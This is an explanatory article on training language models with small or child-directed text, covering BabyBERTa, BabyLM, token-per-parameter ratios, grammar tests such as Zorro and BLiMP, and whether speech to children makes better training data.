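# Training language models on small, child-directed and simplified text: BabyBERTa, TinyStories and the question of data quantity and quality

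## What is data-efficient pretraining, and how is it measured?

Data-efficient pretraining means training a capable language model on much less text than usual. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict missing or upcoming pieces of text. The large models of 2026 train on tens of trillions of these pieces, while researchers in this field use millions or hundreds of millions of words. Their best-known results are BabyBERTa (2021), a small model trained on transcripts of adults talking to children, and TinyStories (2023), a collection of simple stories generated by larger models to train smaller ones. The field has also had a yearly competition, the BabyLM Challenge, since 2023.

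Researchers train models on small datasets partly to model how children learn. Linguists have long argued over the "poverty of the stimulus", the claim that children hear too little language to learn grammar from it alone and must be born with some of the knowledge. A model trained on billions of words is poor evidence either way, because no child hears that much. If a model learns grammar from about as many words as a child hears, the input evidently contains enough information for at least one kind of learner, though children may learn differently.

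The other reason is practical. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computing used for pretraining quadruples. If that continues, developers will run short of new text before they run short of computing power. Cheap small-scale training also lets poorer research groups take part.

The two aims can conflict. An engineer may be willing to train a model on the same text hundreds of times, but no child learns that way. This is partly why *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the competition's latest call for papers, limits repetition.

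### Predicting next words and hidden words

Take the sentence "The girl put her wet shoes by the door." A causal language model, the type behind GPT, reads from left to right and predicts each word from the words before it. After "The girl put her wet" it assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary: perhaps 8% to "shoes", a little more to "hair", almost nothing to "because". A masked language model, the type behind BERT and its successor RoBERTa, gets the whole sentence with "shoes" hidden and fills the gap from both sides. Now "by the door" counts as evidence too, and "shoes" might rise to 40%. (The percentages are invented.)

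For both types of model, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct word. At 8% the penalty is 2.53, at 40% it is 0.92, and at 100% it is zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. A causal model learns from a prediction at nearly every word. BERT's usual training method hides only about 15% of the text on each pass, so a masked model makes fewer predictions per sentence but has more context for each.

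### Words, tokens and repeated reading

Models read text as tokens. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into whole words and parts of words, so "shoes" may stay whole while "shoelaces" becomes "shoe" and "laces". English text usually has more tokens than words. *BabyBERTa* (Huebner, Sulem and colleagues, 2021) puts RoBERTa's training text at 30 billion words and at most 40 billion tokens. The number of tokens also depends on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the training text for Motif 3, a recent large model, comes to 12.5 trillion tokens with the model's own tokenizer and would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the others tested. BabyLM avoids this problem by counting words separated by spaces.

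Corpus size is the amount of distinct text, while exposure is the amount of text a model reads, counting repeats. If a model reads a 1,000-word article ten times, the article adds 1,000 words to the corpus size and 10,000 to the exposure. One full pass over the corpus is an epoch. *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* (2026) reports 42.1 billion distinct tokens and 144.2 billion tokens of training for one model, or about 3.4 passes on average. The choice of measure can change comparisons a good deal. RoBERTa's corpus is 6,000 times the size of BabyBERTa's, which has 5 million words. But BabyBERTa made ten passes and RoBERTa, by Huebner and colleagues' estimate, made at least forty, so RoBERTa's exposure was at least 24,000 times BabyBERTa's.

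Synthetic text, which another model wrote or rewrote, complicates both counts because that model may have been trained on trillions of tokens. BabyLM's 2026 rules count a helper model's output towards the entrant's word budget but don't restrict the helper's own training.

### How much text children and models get

Estimates of how many words children hear are extrapolated from recorded samples, and they differ. Huebner and colleagues use 10 to 50 million words by about age six, a range they take from a 1995 book by the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three estimates for age five: 15 to 55 million words, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million.

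*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) gives a newer estimate, based on transcribed recordings of 42 children, of about 1,537 words an hour of speech addressed to the child. At twelve waking hours a day, that makes 561,000 words a month, or about 40 million by the sixth birthday. A child one standard deviation below the median would have heard about 24 million by then, and a child one standard deviation above it about 69 million. The estimate is on the high side, since it reaches 6.7 million words a year without overheard speech, whereas *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) bases the challenge's budget on 2 to 7 million a year with overheard speech included. The difference may be partly due to the assumption that adults keep up the recorded rate for all twelve hours, but both estimates put the total in the tens of millions of words.

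Researchers have settled on two training-set sizes, 10 million and 100 million words. The larger is roughly the number of words a child has heard by early adolescence. For much larger training sets, the table draws on technical reports about large models with openly available weights: *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), *K2-Horizon* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

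| Learner, budget or model | Amount of text | What the figure counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child by about age six | 10–50 million words | words heard | Huebner and colleagues |
| Child by age six, newer estimate | about 40 million words | words addressed to the child | calculated from *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* |
| BabyLM, small budget | 10 million words | distinct text; exposure up to 100 million | Choshen and colleagues |
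| BabyLM, large budget | 100 million words | distinct text; exposure up to 1 billion | Choshen and colleagues |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 30 billion words | distinct text | Huebner and colleagues |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 15.1 trillion tokens | pretraining, before a further 1.9 trillion in a later stage | *K2-Horizon* |
| Solar Open | 19.7 trillion tokens | pretraining | *Solar Open Technical Report* |
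| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion tokens | pretraining | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion tokens | all stages of the base model | *GLM-5* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens | pretraining | *DeepSeek-V4* |

If four tokens make about three words, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on roughly half a million times as many words as a six-year-old at the top of the older range has heard. The comparison is rough because much of the model's training text is code or mathematics.

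Developers usually disclose the size of the training text and little else about it. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 27 open-weight releases against a fixed list of criteria. Of these, 23 adequately described the size of the data, but none adequately broke it down by subject area. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of a model's success comes from the choice of text.

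### Tokens per parameter

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens read. With a fixed amount of computing, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. This became the Chinchilla rule, named after the model they trained to test it. If D = 20N, training takes 120N² operations, so the best use of 7 × 10²⁰ operations is to train a model of about 2.4 billion parameters on 48 billion tokens. Developers with small budgets still plan this way. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model whose developers had about $4,000 for pretraining and arrived at nearly these figures.

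Large developers now train models on far more text than the rule suggests. The rule minimises the cost of training, but a company also pays each time somebody uses the model. Small models are cheaper to run, so it can make sense to train one for much longer. Llama 2 was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion a year later, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Kim and colleagues put current practice at around 2,000 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, or over 3,100 per parameter.

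The very largest models are further from the old rule than they appear from their total parameter counts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and 21 training tokens per parameter, but it uses only 49 billion parameters on any one token. The computation needed depends on the parameters in use, and counting only those gives about 670 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that fresh text would always be available, so their rule for allocating compute doesn't cover what to do when the text runs out. In that situation, a model can have more parameters than distinct training tokens. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million distinct tokens, which is one token for every seven parameters in the largest model.

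### Testing what a model has learned

Most grammar tests in this field use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one small way, only one of them grammatical:

- The toys on the table are red.
- The toys on the table is red.

The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each sentence, without asking it a question. For a causal model, the tester adds up the penalties word by word. If the penalties total 22.1 for the first sentence and 24.3 for the second, the model assigns the first a higher probability and passes. Random guessing would pass 50% of the time. A masked model has no such left-to-right sum, so testers add up its errors at each position instead, often by hiding one word at a time. The result is called a "pseudo log-likelihood". BabyLM accepts any model architecture that can produce either kind of score.

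A single pair is weak evidence, because a model might get this one wrong by matching the verb to the nearest noun, "table", or get another one right because the correct sentence happens to contain more common words. Test designers therefore generate pairs in bulk from templates. BLiMP, the standard English test, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Many of its words hardly ever occur in speech to children, so a model trained on that speech may fail a pair because it has never seen a word, even if it has learned the grammar. Huebner and colleagues therefore built a test called Zorro from words in BabyBERTa's own vocabulary, with 23 types of pair covering 13 grammatical phenomena. They chose the word lists so that each list's words occur about equally often in speech to children, simplified news and Wikipedia. As a check, they also scored a baseline that picks the sentence with the more frequent words.

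Minimal pairs mostly don't test meaning. To test it, researchers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on labelled examples of a task, and then score it on new examples. One such task is deciding whether "The girl owns shoes" follows from "The girl put her wet shoes by the door". The score reflects the labelled examples as well as the pretraining, which makes models harder to compare. Large models can often pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt instead, but Choshen and colleagues report that this ability is hard to instil in models of BabyLM size.

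Validation loss is the average penalty per token on text that the developers kept out of training:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it),

where T is the number of tokens. A loss of 3.43 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. The measure moves smoothly, so it picks up improvements too small to change a test score, and Kim and colleagues found that it tracked their models' benchmark results. But it only supports comparisons on the same held-out text with the same tokenizer. Children's stories are easier to predict than newspapers, and a low loss on stories may owe more to the stories than to the model.

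### What "three times more data-efficient" means

A claim like this should mean that the baseline needs three times as much text to reach the same score. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a standard model gets 70% on a grammar test after 10 million words, 75% after 30 million and 76% after 100 million. A new method that gets 75% from 10 million words is three times as efficient, but one that gets 76%, just one point more, is ten times as efficient. Small gains produce very large multiples wherever the baseline's curve is nearly flat.

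The measured gain in data efficiency also depends on the baseline. Kim and colleagues found their best recipe 5.17 times as data-efficient as standard training, measured by validation loss on web text. They calculated this figure by comparing limits extrapolated from fitted curves, assuming unlimited computing for both methods. They found a 17.5-fold gain when they applied related methods to further training on mathematical text and compared downstream results with those from another team's default settings.

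RoBERTa trained on 6,000 times as many words as BabyBERTa and scored within half a point of it on Zorro, but 6,000 is only an upper bound on how much more data RoBERTa's design needs to match BabyBERTa. The same design scored far lower after 10 million words, twice BabyBERTa's training data, and the comparison includes no version of it between 10 million and 30 billion. RoBERTa could have caught up anywhere in that interval, so the true factor lies somewhere between 2 and 6,000.

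### What people mean by "quality"

Researchers in this field often claim that better text can replace more text, but "better" can refer to several properties that do not always occur together.

Simple text, such as TinyStories, has short sentences and a small vocabulary. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), sentences from CHILDES, the main archive of conversations with children, average 4.5 tokens, compared with 15.1 in the language models' training text.

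Simple text can still contain errors, duplicates, stray code and abuse. Although a large part of the earlier BabyLM corpus came from sources for children, an analysis found it more toxic than BERT's training text. Choshen and colleagues then released a detoxified corpus in 2026.

Many developers of large models consider a text high-quality if it contains facts, explanations or reasoning worth learning. The GLM-5 team trained a "World Knowledge" classifier, partly on Wikipedia entries, to find useful pages in web text that was of medium to low quality by another standard.

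A corpus can also be varied, which is a property of the whole collection rather than of any single document. NVIDIA's developers treat variety and quality as separate goals that they have to balance. They trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 15 trillion tokens from a mixture that favoured variety, then on 5 trillion from one that favoured quality.

Finally, training text can resemble the test questions. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the developers generated practice questions modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks, not the test portions. In a trial run of 100 billion tokens, adding these questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. The score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, rose from 64.8 to 66.6, and mathematics scores hardly changed. Some of the GPQA gain may come from real knowledge of science and some from familiarity with that style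 of question, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much comes from each.

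## How did BabyBERTa learn grammar from five million words?

Huebner and colleagues built BabyBERTa to find out how much English grammar a masked language model could learn from roughly the speech a child hears by age six. Their best model scored 80.5% on the Zorro grammar test, within a point of RoBERTa. The size of the gap depends heavily on the scoring method, and RoBERTa leads by 12 points under a second method in the same paper.

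### The text and the model

The training text, AO-CHILDES ("AO" stands for "age-ordered"), has about 5 million words that American adults said to children aged one to six. Huebner and Willits had compiled such a corpus in *Distributional Information in Speech to Children* and sorted it by the child's age to see whether the clues to a word's category change as children get older. Most of the transcripts record casual talk at home, though some come from laboratory sessions such as book-reading. Utterances average 6.4 words, and 42% are questions. The text is messy because adults make up words, imitate ducks, sing nursery rhymes and break off mid-sentence.

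BabyBERTa is a smaller version of RoBERTa-base, with about 8 million parameters instead of 125 million. It has 8 layers, or successive stages of processing, instead of 12. Each layer has 8 attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and represents every token with 256 numbers (its "hidden units") instead of 768. The researchers chose a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, instead of about 50,000, because an average six-year-old knows an estimated 5,000 to 6,000 root words. Training took two hours on one consumer graphics card, while RoBERTa took a day on 1,024 much more powerful ones.

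RoBERTa reads several sentences at a time, but BabyBERTa reads one. The researchers removed the few sentences longer than 128 tokens instead of cutting them short. BabyBERTa scored one or two points lower on Zorro when it read several sentences together. Opper, Morrison and Siddharth (2023) found a bigger difference in *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition*, where they trained a wider version of the model on BabyLM's 10-million-word corpus. Their model scored 73.1 on BLiMP when it read one line at a time and 66.0 when it read fixed-length blocks that could begin or end mid-sentence. Part of that gap may come from the mix of text, because lines of speech are short and make up 80% of the corpus's lines but only 56% of its tokens.

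BabyBERTa's training program also makes ten copies of each sentence and hides a different random selection of tokens in each copy. If the model is trained on all ten copies, its exposure is 50 million words, the top of the range that Huebner and colleagues give for a six-year-old.

### How Zorro keeps word frequency out of the comparison

Zorro has 2,000 minimal pairs for each of its 23 types. A program builds them by filling sentence templates with random words, so many of the sentences are absurd, such as one in which a lie rests on a foot. Huebner and colleagues wanted absurd sentences because a model could otherwise pass some pairs by knowing which words tend to go together.

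The word lists are balanced so that their total counts differ by no more than about 1,000 from one corpus to another. If a model trained on speech beats one trained on Wikipedia, the reason can't simply be that the test words appeared more often in its training text. The lists aren't balanced for word sense, however, so a model may have learned a word well in a sense that the test doesn't use. Always choosing the sentence with the more frequent words scores 50%, no better than guessing.

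Zorro is easier than BLiMP, partly on purpose. Its templates are simpler, and the researchers left out types of sentence pair on which earlier models had done badly. A score of 80 on Zorro is therefore weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge than the same score on BLiMP.

### The targets that RoBERTa leaves visible

RoBERTa-base scored about 81 on Zorro after its usual training on 30 billion words. When Huebner and colleagues trained the same design on the 5 million words of speech, it scored only 59.2. Making the model smaller was not enough to close the gap, and the decisive change was to how the training program hides words.

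RoBERTa inherited its hiding rule from BERT, and Yang, Sulem and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping Small & High Performance Language Models with Unmasking-Removal Training Policy*, set it out beside BabyBERTa's. Take a sentence of 20 tokens. Both rules pick 15% of them, or 3 tokens, as targets, and the model pays a penalty only for its predictions at those positions. Under RoBERTa's rule, each target has an 80% chance of disappearing behind a mask symbol, a 10% chance of giving way to a random token, and a 10% chance of staying where it is, in plain sight. BabyBERTa's rule masks a target 90% of the time, replaces it 10% of the time and never leaves it visible. Ten copies of the sentence contain 30 targets, which on average divide up like this:

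| | Masked | Replaced at random | Left visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa's rule | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| BabyBERTa's rule | 27 | 3 | 0 |

BERT's developers left some targets visible to prepare the model for fine-tuning, in which the text contains no mask symbols. But the model can predict a visible target correctly by copying it, and *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) reports that these predictions contribute little to learning even at ordinary scale. Masking every target worked better than BERT's rule on every task but one.

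Three wasted targets in 30 would hardly explain a large drop in the score. The rule has a bigger effect on how the model learns to treat a word it can see. Under RoBERTa's rule, a word visible at a target position is the right answer in 3 cases out of 6. Random replacements rarely fit the sentence, so a visible word that does fit is almost certainly right, and the model can succeed by copying it. Under BabyBERTa's rule, a visible word at a target position is always a random replacement, so the model has to work out the answer from the surrounding words.

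### Two ways of scoring the same model

Huebner and colleagues got their main results with whole-sentence scoring, which gives the model the full sentence with nothing hidden and adds up its penalties at every position. They repeated the test with word-by-word scoring, which hides each token in turn and adds up the penalties for the hidden tokens. The scores below are averages over ten runs for BabyBERTa and three for RoBERTa-base, except for the 30-billion-word model, which has only one run.

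| Model | Training text | Visible targets in training | Whole-sentence score | Word-by-word score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BabyBERTa | 5 million words of speech | no | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| BabyBERTa | 5 million words of speech | yes | 60.5 | 77.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5 million words of speech | yes | 59.9 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 10 million words of Wikipedia and books | yes | 64.4 | 78.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 30 billion words | yes | 82.5 | 90.2 |

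With whole-sentence scoring, removing visible targets adds 17 points. With word-by-word scoring it adds less than half a point.

Suppose a model has learned to give "are" a probability of 30% and "is" a probability of 5% in "The toys on the table ___ red". (These numbers are invented.) With the verb hidden, the penalties are 1.20 for "are" and 3.00 for "is", a clear preference for "are".

When the verb is left visible instead, a model that has fully learned RoBERTa's rule estimates how likely that verb is to be the original. A random replacement has only a 1 in 8,192 chance of being any particular token, so either verb is far more likely to be original than random. The model's estimate is 99.97% for "are" and 99.77% for "is", and the penalties shrink to 0.0003 and 0.0023. The model still slightly prefers "are", but a small error anywhere else in the sentence can outweigh a difference of 0.002.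 A model trained under BabyBERTa's rule ignores the visible verb and still predicts 30% and 5%, so the two methods give the same result.

On this account, the small model had learned nearly as much grammar with visible targets as without them, but whole-sentence scoring did not show this. Another of the 2021 experiments fits this explanation. Huebner and colleagues started training with no visible targets and gradually raised their share to the usual 10%. The model did much better than a standard one early on but ended up no better, presumably because it learned to copy once copying helped.

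Huebner and colleagues defend whole-sentence scoring as closer to what people do, since people see the whole sentence when they judge it. That may be a good reason to want models that work this way. But word-by-word scoring is a fairer test of what a model has learned from its text, because it doesn't penalize the model for a tendency to copy that has nothing to do with grammar.

### What remains of "comparable to RoBERTa"

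By the fairer method, BabyBERTa gets 22% of pairs wrong and the full RoBERTa gets about 10% wrong. RoBERTa-base needs only 10 million words to match BabyBERTa, so BabyBERTa is about twice as data-efficient, not thousands of times. The factor of two is itself uncertain, because BabyBERTa was trained on transcribed speech and RoBERTa-base on written text.

The smaller design helped. When both models are trained on the same 5 million words of speech, BabyBERTa beats RoBERTa-base by more than 5 points, whichever masking rule BabyBERTa uses. It also matches a model 15 times its size trained on twice as much text, and a desktop computer can train BabyBERTa in an afternoon.

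Even this advantage disappears on BLiMP. With word-by-word scoring, BabyBERTa gets 61.6 and RoBERTa-base trained on the same speech gets 62.1. RoBERTa-base gets 74.1 when trained on 10 million words, and the full RoBERTa gets 85.4. BLiMP's unfamiliar vocabulary probably lowers the scores of both models trained on speech.

The headline score of 80.5 was also the best of ten runs, as Huebner and colleagues note on their slides. They later posted revised scores on the model's page, 80.3 for the best BabyBERTa and 82.6 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa gained because they restored capital letters to names in the test sentences, and it had mostly seen names with capitals. BabyBERTa lost a little when they removed ambiguous words such as "Spanish", which can be a noun or an adjective. The three versions they released, picked at random from the ten, score 80.3, 78.6 and 74.5 with whole-sentence scoring and 79.9,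 78.2 and 78.1 with word-by-word scoring. These models differ only in their random starting values, which change the whole-sentence score by almost 6 points.

Removing visible targets may still have benefits that Zorro doesn't show. The follow-up study, by Yang and two of BabyBERTa's developers, fine-tuned BabyBERTa on three tasks about who did what to whom in a sentence. In the hardest, QAMR, the model answers a question by marking the right words in a given sentence. Removing visible targets raised the score only from 53.4 to 54.0 for models pretrained on speech, but from 68.7 to 77.4 for those pretrained on Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia models, 5 points of the gain remained after further training on 100 million tokens with RoBERTa's rule. Fine-tuning doesn't involve scoring whole sentences, so these models had evidently learned something more useful. The full RoBERTa scored 90.6, which shows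 how far behind the speech-trained models are outside grammar tests.

### Speech, simplified news and Wikipedia

Huebner and colleagues also trained BabyBERTa on two kinds of written text, Wikipedia articles and AO-Newsela. AO-Newsela consists of 1,911 news articles, each with four or five versions that professional writers simplified for children at different reading levels. With whole-sentence scoring, BabyBERTa averaged 79.0 on Zorro over ten runs when trained on the simplified news, 77.2 when trained on child-directed speech and 73.0 when trained on Wikipedia.

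The model trained on Wikipedia did worse than the one trained on child-directed speech, even though it was trained on more words. Both models processed the same number of sentences, about 4.2 million counting repeats, but Wikipedia's sentences are almost four times as long. The Wikipedia model therefore processed about 103 million words and the speech model about 27 million. The speech model's training ended after fewer than six of the ten copies of its data.

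The Wikipedia model did especially badly on pairs involving questions, which hardly ever occur in encyclopedia articles. Only about 1% of sentences in the simplified news corpus are questions, yet the model trained on it scored best, so a few thousand examples may be enough.

On BLiMP, with word-by-word scoring, the model trained on child-directed speech scored lowest, at 61.6, compared with 64.4 for simplified news and 64.6 for Wikipedia. Each score comes from a single model, and BLiMP's vocabulary favours written text. Still, the 2021 results alone don't establish that child-directed speech is better training text than ordinary prose. Its effect on grammar scores in later work has been mixed, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

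### Does it help to start with speech?

If speech to young children is a good foundation for harder text, a model should do better when it is trained on the speech first. To test this, Huebner and colleagues stopped shuffling the sentences and trained BabyBERTa on one corpus after the other.

| Read first | Read last | Zorro score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech to children | Simplified news | 80.3 |
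| Simplified news | Speech to children | 74.3 |
| Wikipedia | Simplified news | 77.8 |
| Simplified news | Wikipedia | 78.4 |

They concluded that early speech gives the model a scaffold for later learning. The runs with Wikipedia rule out one alternative explanation, that finishing with the simplified news always helps. But finishing with speech may hurt, perhaps because the model partly forgets what it learned from longer sentences. The results suggest that it does, since starting with speech instead of Wikipedia gains 2.5 points, while finishing with speech instead of Wikipedia loses 4.1.

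Training in a fixed order also gave worse results overall than random sampling. The ten copies of a sentence end up next to each other, so each step contains less variety. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that an ordered corpus beats a shuffled one. On BabyLM's corpus, Opper and colleagues found no ordering that was significantly better than random sampling, though moving from the simplest sources to the most complex scored marginally higher. Ordering began to help on a control corpus with less simple speech.

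BabyBERTa did better with mixed sources, scoring 83.8 after training on speech, simplified news and Wikipedia together, and 78.9 after a similar number of sentences from Wikipedia alone. With whole-sentence scoring, BabyBERTa trained on the mixture outscored the full RoBERTa. On BLiMP, it scored 69.1 with the mixture, which was higher than with any of the three sources alone but well below RoBERTa's 85.4. The mixed corpus was both more varied and simpler than Wikipedia, so the comparison can't separate the effects of variety and simplicity.

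### Which constructions BabyBERTa missed

Scores vary widely between constructions around the average of 78 or 80. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) retested the released BabyBERTa and compared it with a very simple model trained on the same speech. This "5-gram" model predicts each word from the four before it and has no other access to sentence structure. The table gives both models' scores for 10 of Zorro's 23 types, with made-up examples.

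| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | BabyBERTa | 5-gram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the girl sing? | Can the girl sings? | 97 | 56 |
| They gave the dog a ball. | The dog gave they a ball. | 95 | 100 |
| Look at this red shoe. | Look at this red shoes. | 90 | 50 |
| The toy by the chair is red. | The toys by the chair is red. | 73 | 50 |
| The toys that I like are red. | The toy that I like are red. | 65 | 51 |
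| Would Tom ever sell the car? | Tom would ever sell the car? | 65 | 48 |
| No dog ate more than two bones. | No dog ate at least two bones. | 65 | 45 |
| What did Tom eat while holding the cup? | What did Tom eat the cup while holding? | 56 | 66 |
| Tom got one red hat and Ann got two. | Tom got one hat and Ann got two red. | 55 | 67 |
| She will buy herself a hat. | She will buy himself a hat. | 52 | 49 |

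BabyBERTa does well on agreement between neighbouring words and on the form of simple questions. It does worse when other words separate the subject from its verb. *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input* (2024) reports the same weakness in models trained on the speech around one child. Those models were near chance on agreement across a relative clause such as "that I like".

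Huebner and colleagues describe BabyBERTa as performing at chance on five constructions: the gender of "himself" and "herself", ellipsis (leaving out a repeated noun), "at least" and "more than" after "no", words such as "ever" that need a question or a negative, and questions that ungrammatically move a word out of a "while" clause. In the later test, it scored a little above chance on some of these.

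The 5-gram model's average was far lower than BabyBERTa's, 63.4 against 78.9, but it did better on 8 of the 23 types. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also wrote a simple rule for each type, based on word endings, positions or the presence of a particular word, and these rules averaged 94%. For the pairs with a "while" clause, for example, it is enough to pick the sentence whose third-last word is "the".

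They argue that a high score on Zorro is therefore weak evidence of grammatical knowledge. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't show that BabyBERTa uses such rules. The people who wrote the rules knew which sentences were correct, and BabyBERTa did not have that information. It also fails on several types of test sentence that a trivial rule would get right, including those with "while" clauses.

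The same researchers then tested models on sentences that linguists had written by hand for a journal and a textbook. These covered 519 sentence types and were much more varied than the sentences in BLiMP or Zorro. A model that looks at only three words at a time did about as well as BabyBERTa, once the researchers had corrected the simpler model's scores for sentence length and word frequency. The simpler model was trained on more text, 100 million words of British English, but one this crude should not match a model that has learned English sentence structure.

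### ToddlerBERTa's 180 training runs

BabyBERTa's settings could be improved, even for small amounts of text. In *ToddlerBERTa*, Çağatan (2023) trained about 180 variants on BabyLM's 10-million-word corpus, which combines speech to children with other transcribed speech, children's books and Wikipedia. The variants came in five sizes, from 750,000 to 92 million parameters, and also differed in the number of passes over the corpus, the number of differently masked copies and the number of sentences processed at each step.

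With the original settings, BabyBERTa scored 66.6 on BLiMP. A model of the same size reached 74.1 when trained with more copies of the text and more passes over it. The best model, with 92 million parameters, reached 76.7. Most of the 10-point gain came from training on the same text more often, while making the model 11 times larger added less than 3 points. The larger model still scored higher, although Huebner and colleagues had kept theirs small to avoid overfitting, which means learning the training text too closely to handle new sentences.

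The winning model trained on each sentence about 100 times, in 20 masked versions over five passes, for a total of about 1 billion words. That is ten times what BabyLM's current rules allow for a corpus of this size. Çağatan also picked the winner by its BLiMP score, so that score is probably slightly inflated. Bazin and colleagues report that entrants with new architectures have since scored 81 on BLiMP from the same number of words.

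The extra training did not help everywhere. Çağatan's best model scored only 58 on BLiMP's "island" constructions, which include questions that pull a word out of a "while" clause, and 64 on sentences with words such as "ever". It also did poorly on MSGS, which tests whether a fine-tuned model generalises by grammar or by surface features such as word order. On a scale from −100 (always surface features) to 100 (always grammar), it scored 2.5, while a standard RoBERTa trained on the same corpus scored 8.2. Çağatan suspects that the heavy repetition made the model favour particular features of its training text.

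## Is speech addressed to children better training text?

BabyBERTa's developers did not settle whether speech to children teaches a model more grammar than the same amount of other text. There are reasons to expect that it would, since such speech has short sentences and many questions, and is highly repetitive. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) found about 28 different three-word sequences per 100 in English speech to children, compared with 68 per 100 in an equal amount of Wikipedia text.

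Much of the repetition comes from "frames", stock openings that leave a slot to fill, such as "Where's the ___?" or "That's a ___". *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2026) cites a finding by Cameron-Faulkner, Lieven and Tomasello that frames begin more than 65% of the utterances children hear. A learner who meets one frame hundreds of times, with a different word in the slot each time, could work out which words are interchangeable and so begin to discover nouns and verbs. But a corpus of short sentences contains few examples of the structures found in longer ones, and a learner may memorise repetitive text without finding any rules in it.

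### Five kinds of text in equal amounts

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained models from scratch on five corpora of about 29 million words each. Four came from CHILDES, Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, and BabyLM's mixed corpus. For the fifth, TinyDialogues, they had GPT-4 write conversations involving a child aged 2, 5, 10 or 15, using lists of words that children of that age know.

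They trained GPT-2, a causal model with 124 million parameters, and RoBERTa-base on each corpus. They used Zorro to test grammar. To test word meaning, they compared the similarity of the models' internal representations of two words with people's ratings of how similar the words were. A score of 1 would mean that the model ranked the word pairs by similarity exactly as people do, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

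| Training text | GPT-2, Zorro | GPT-2, word similarity | RoBERTa, Zorro | RoBERTa, word similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHILDES | 78.3 | 0.24 | 58.4 | 0.14 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5 | 0.42 | 78.5 | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2 | 0.32 | 60.8 | 0.34 |
| Subtitles | 81.0 | 0.38 | 62.6 | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9 | 0.42 | 59.4 | 0.30 |

GPT-2 scored the same on grammar whether it was trained on CHILDES or Wikipedia, even though the grammar test, Zorro, uses only words that are familiar from speech to children. It did better when trained on subtitles or the BabyLM mixture. On word similarity, CHILDES gave the worst results with both models.

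RoBERTa scored 78.5 when trained on the generated dialogue in TinyDialogues, 16 points higher than when trained on subtitles, but format may explain part of that lead. Feng and colleagues fed in TinyDialogues one whole conversation at a time and cut the other corpora into fixed blocks. Fixed blocks also lowered the grammar scores of Opper and colleagues' model. In addition, each RoBERTa score is an average of only two runs.

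TinyDialogues is also a poor imitation of speech to children. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared it with transcripts of real conversations involving toddlers and older children, in classrooms, and among adults. Fragments such as "To who?" made up 31–46% of the real utterances but less than 5% of the generated ones, except in dialogues with two-year-olds. More than half of the generated utterances had at least two verbs or other predicates, compared with 9–27% of the real ones. Even the generated dialogues with two-year-olds averaged 8.2 tokens per utterance, more than real adults used with each other. If TinyDialogues is better training text than CHILDES, it is hardly because it is simpler.

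The CHILDES corpus in this experiment wasn't purely speech to children either. Feng and colleagues kept the children's own lines, which make up about 38% of the talk in CHILDES, because the adults' lines make little sense without them. About 90% of the material involves children aged two to five, so the comparison with TinyDialogues is partly between talk with young children and talk with older ones.

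### Wikipedia in three languages

Padovani and colleagues used only the adults' speech and matched it with Wikipedia text in English, French and German. The corpora ranged from 2.3 million words in French to 4.3 million in English. The researchers trained a causal and a masked model of the same size on each corpus.

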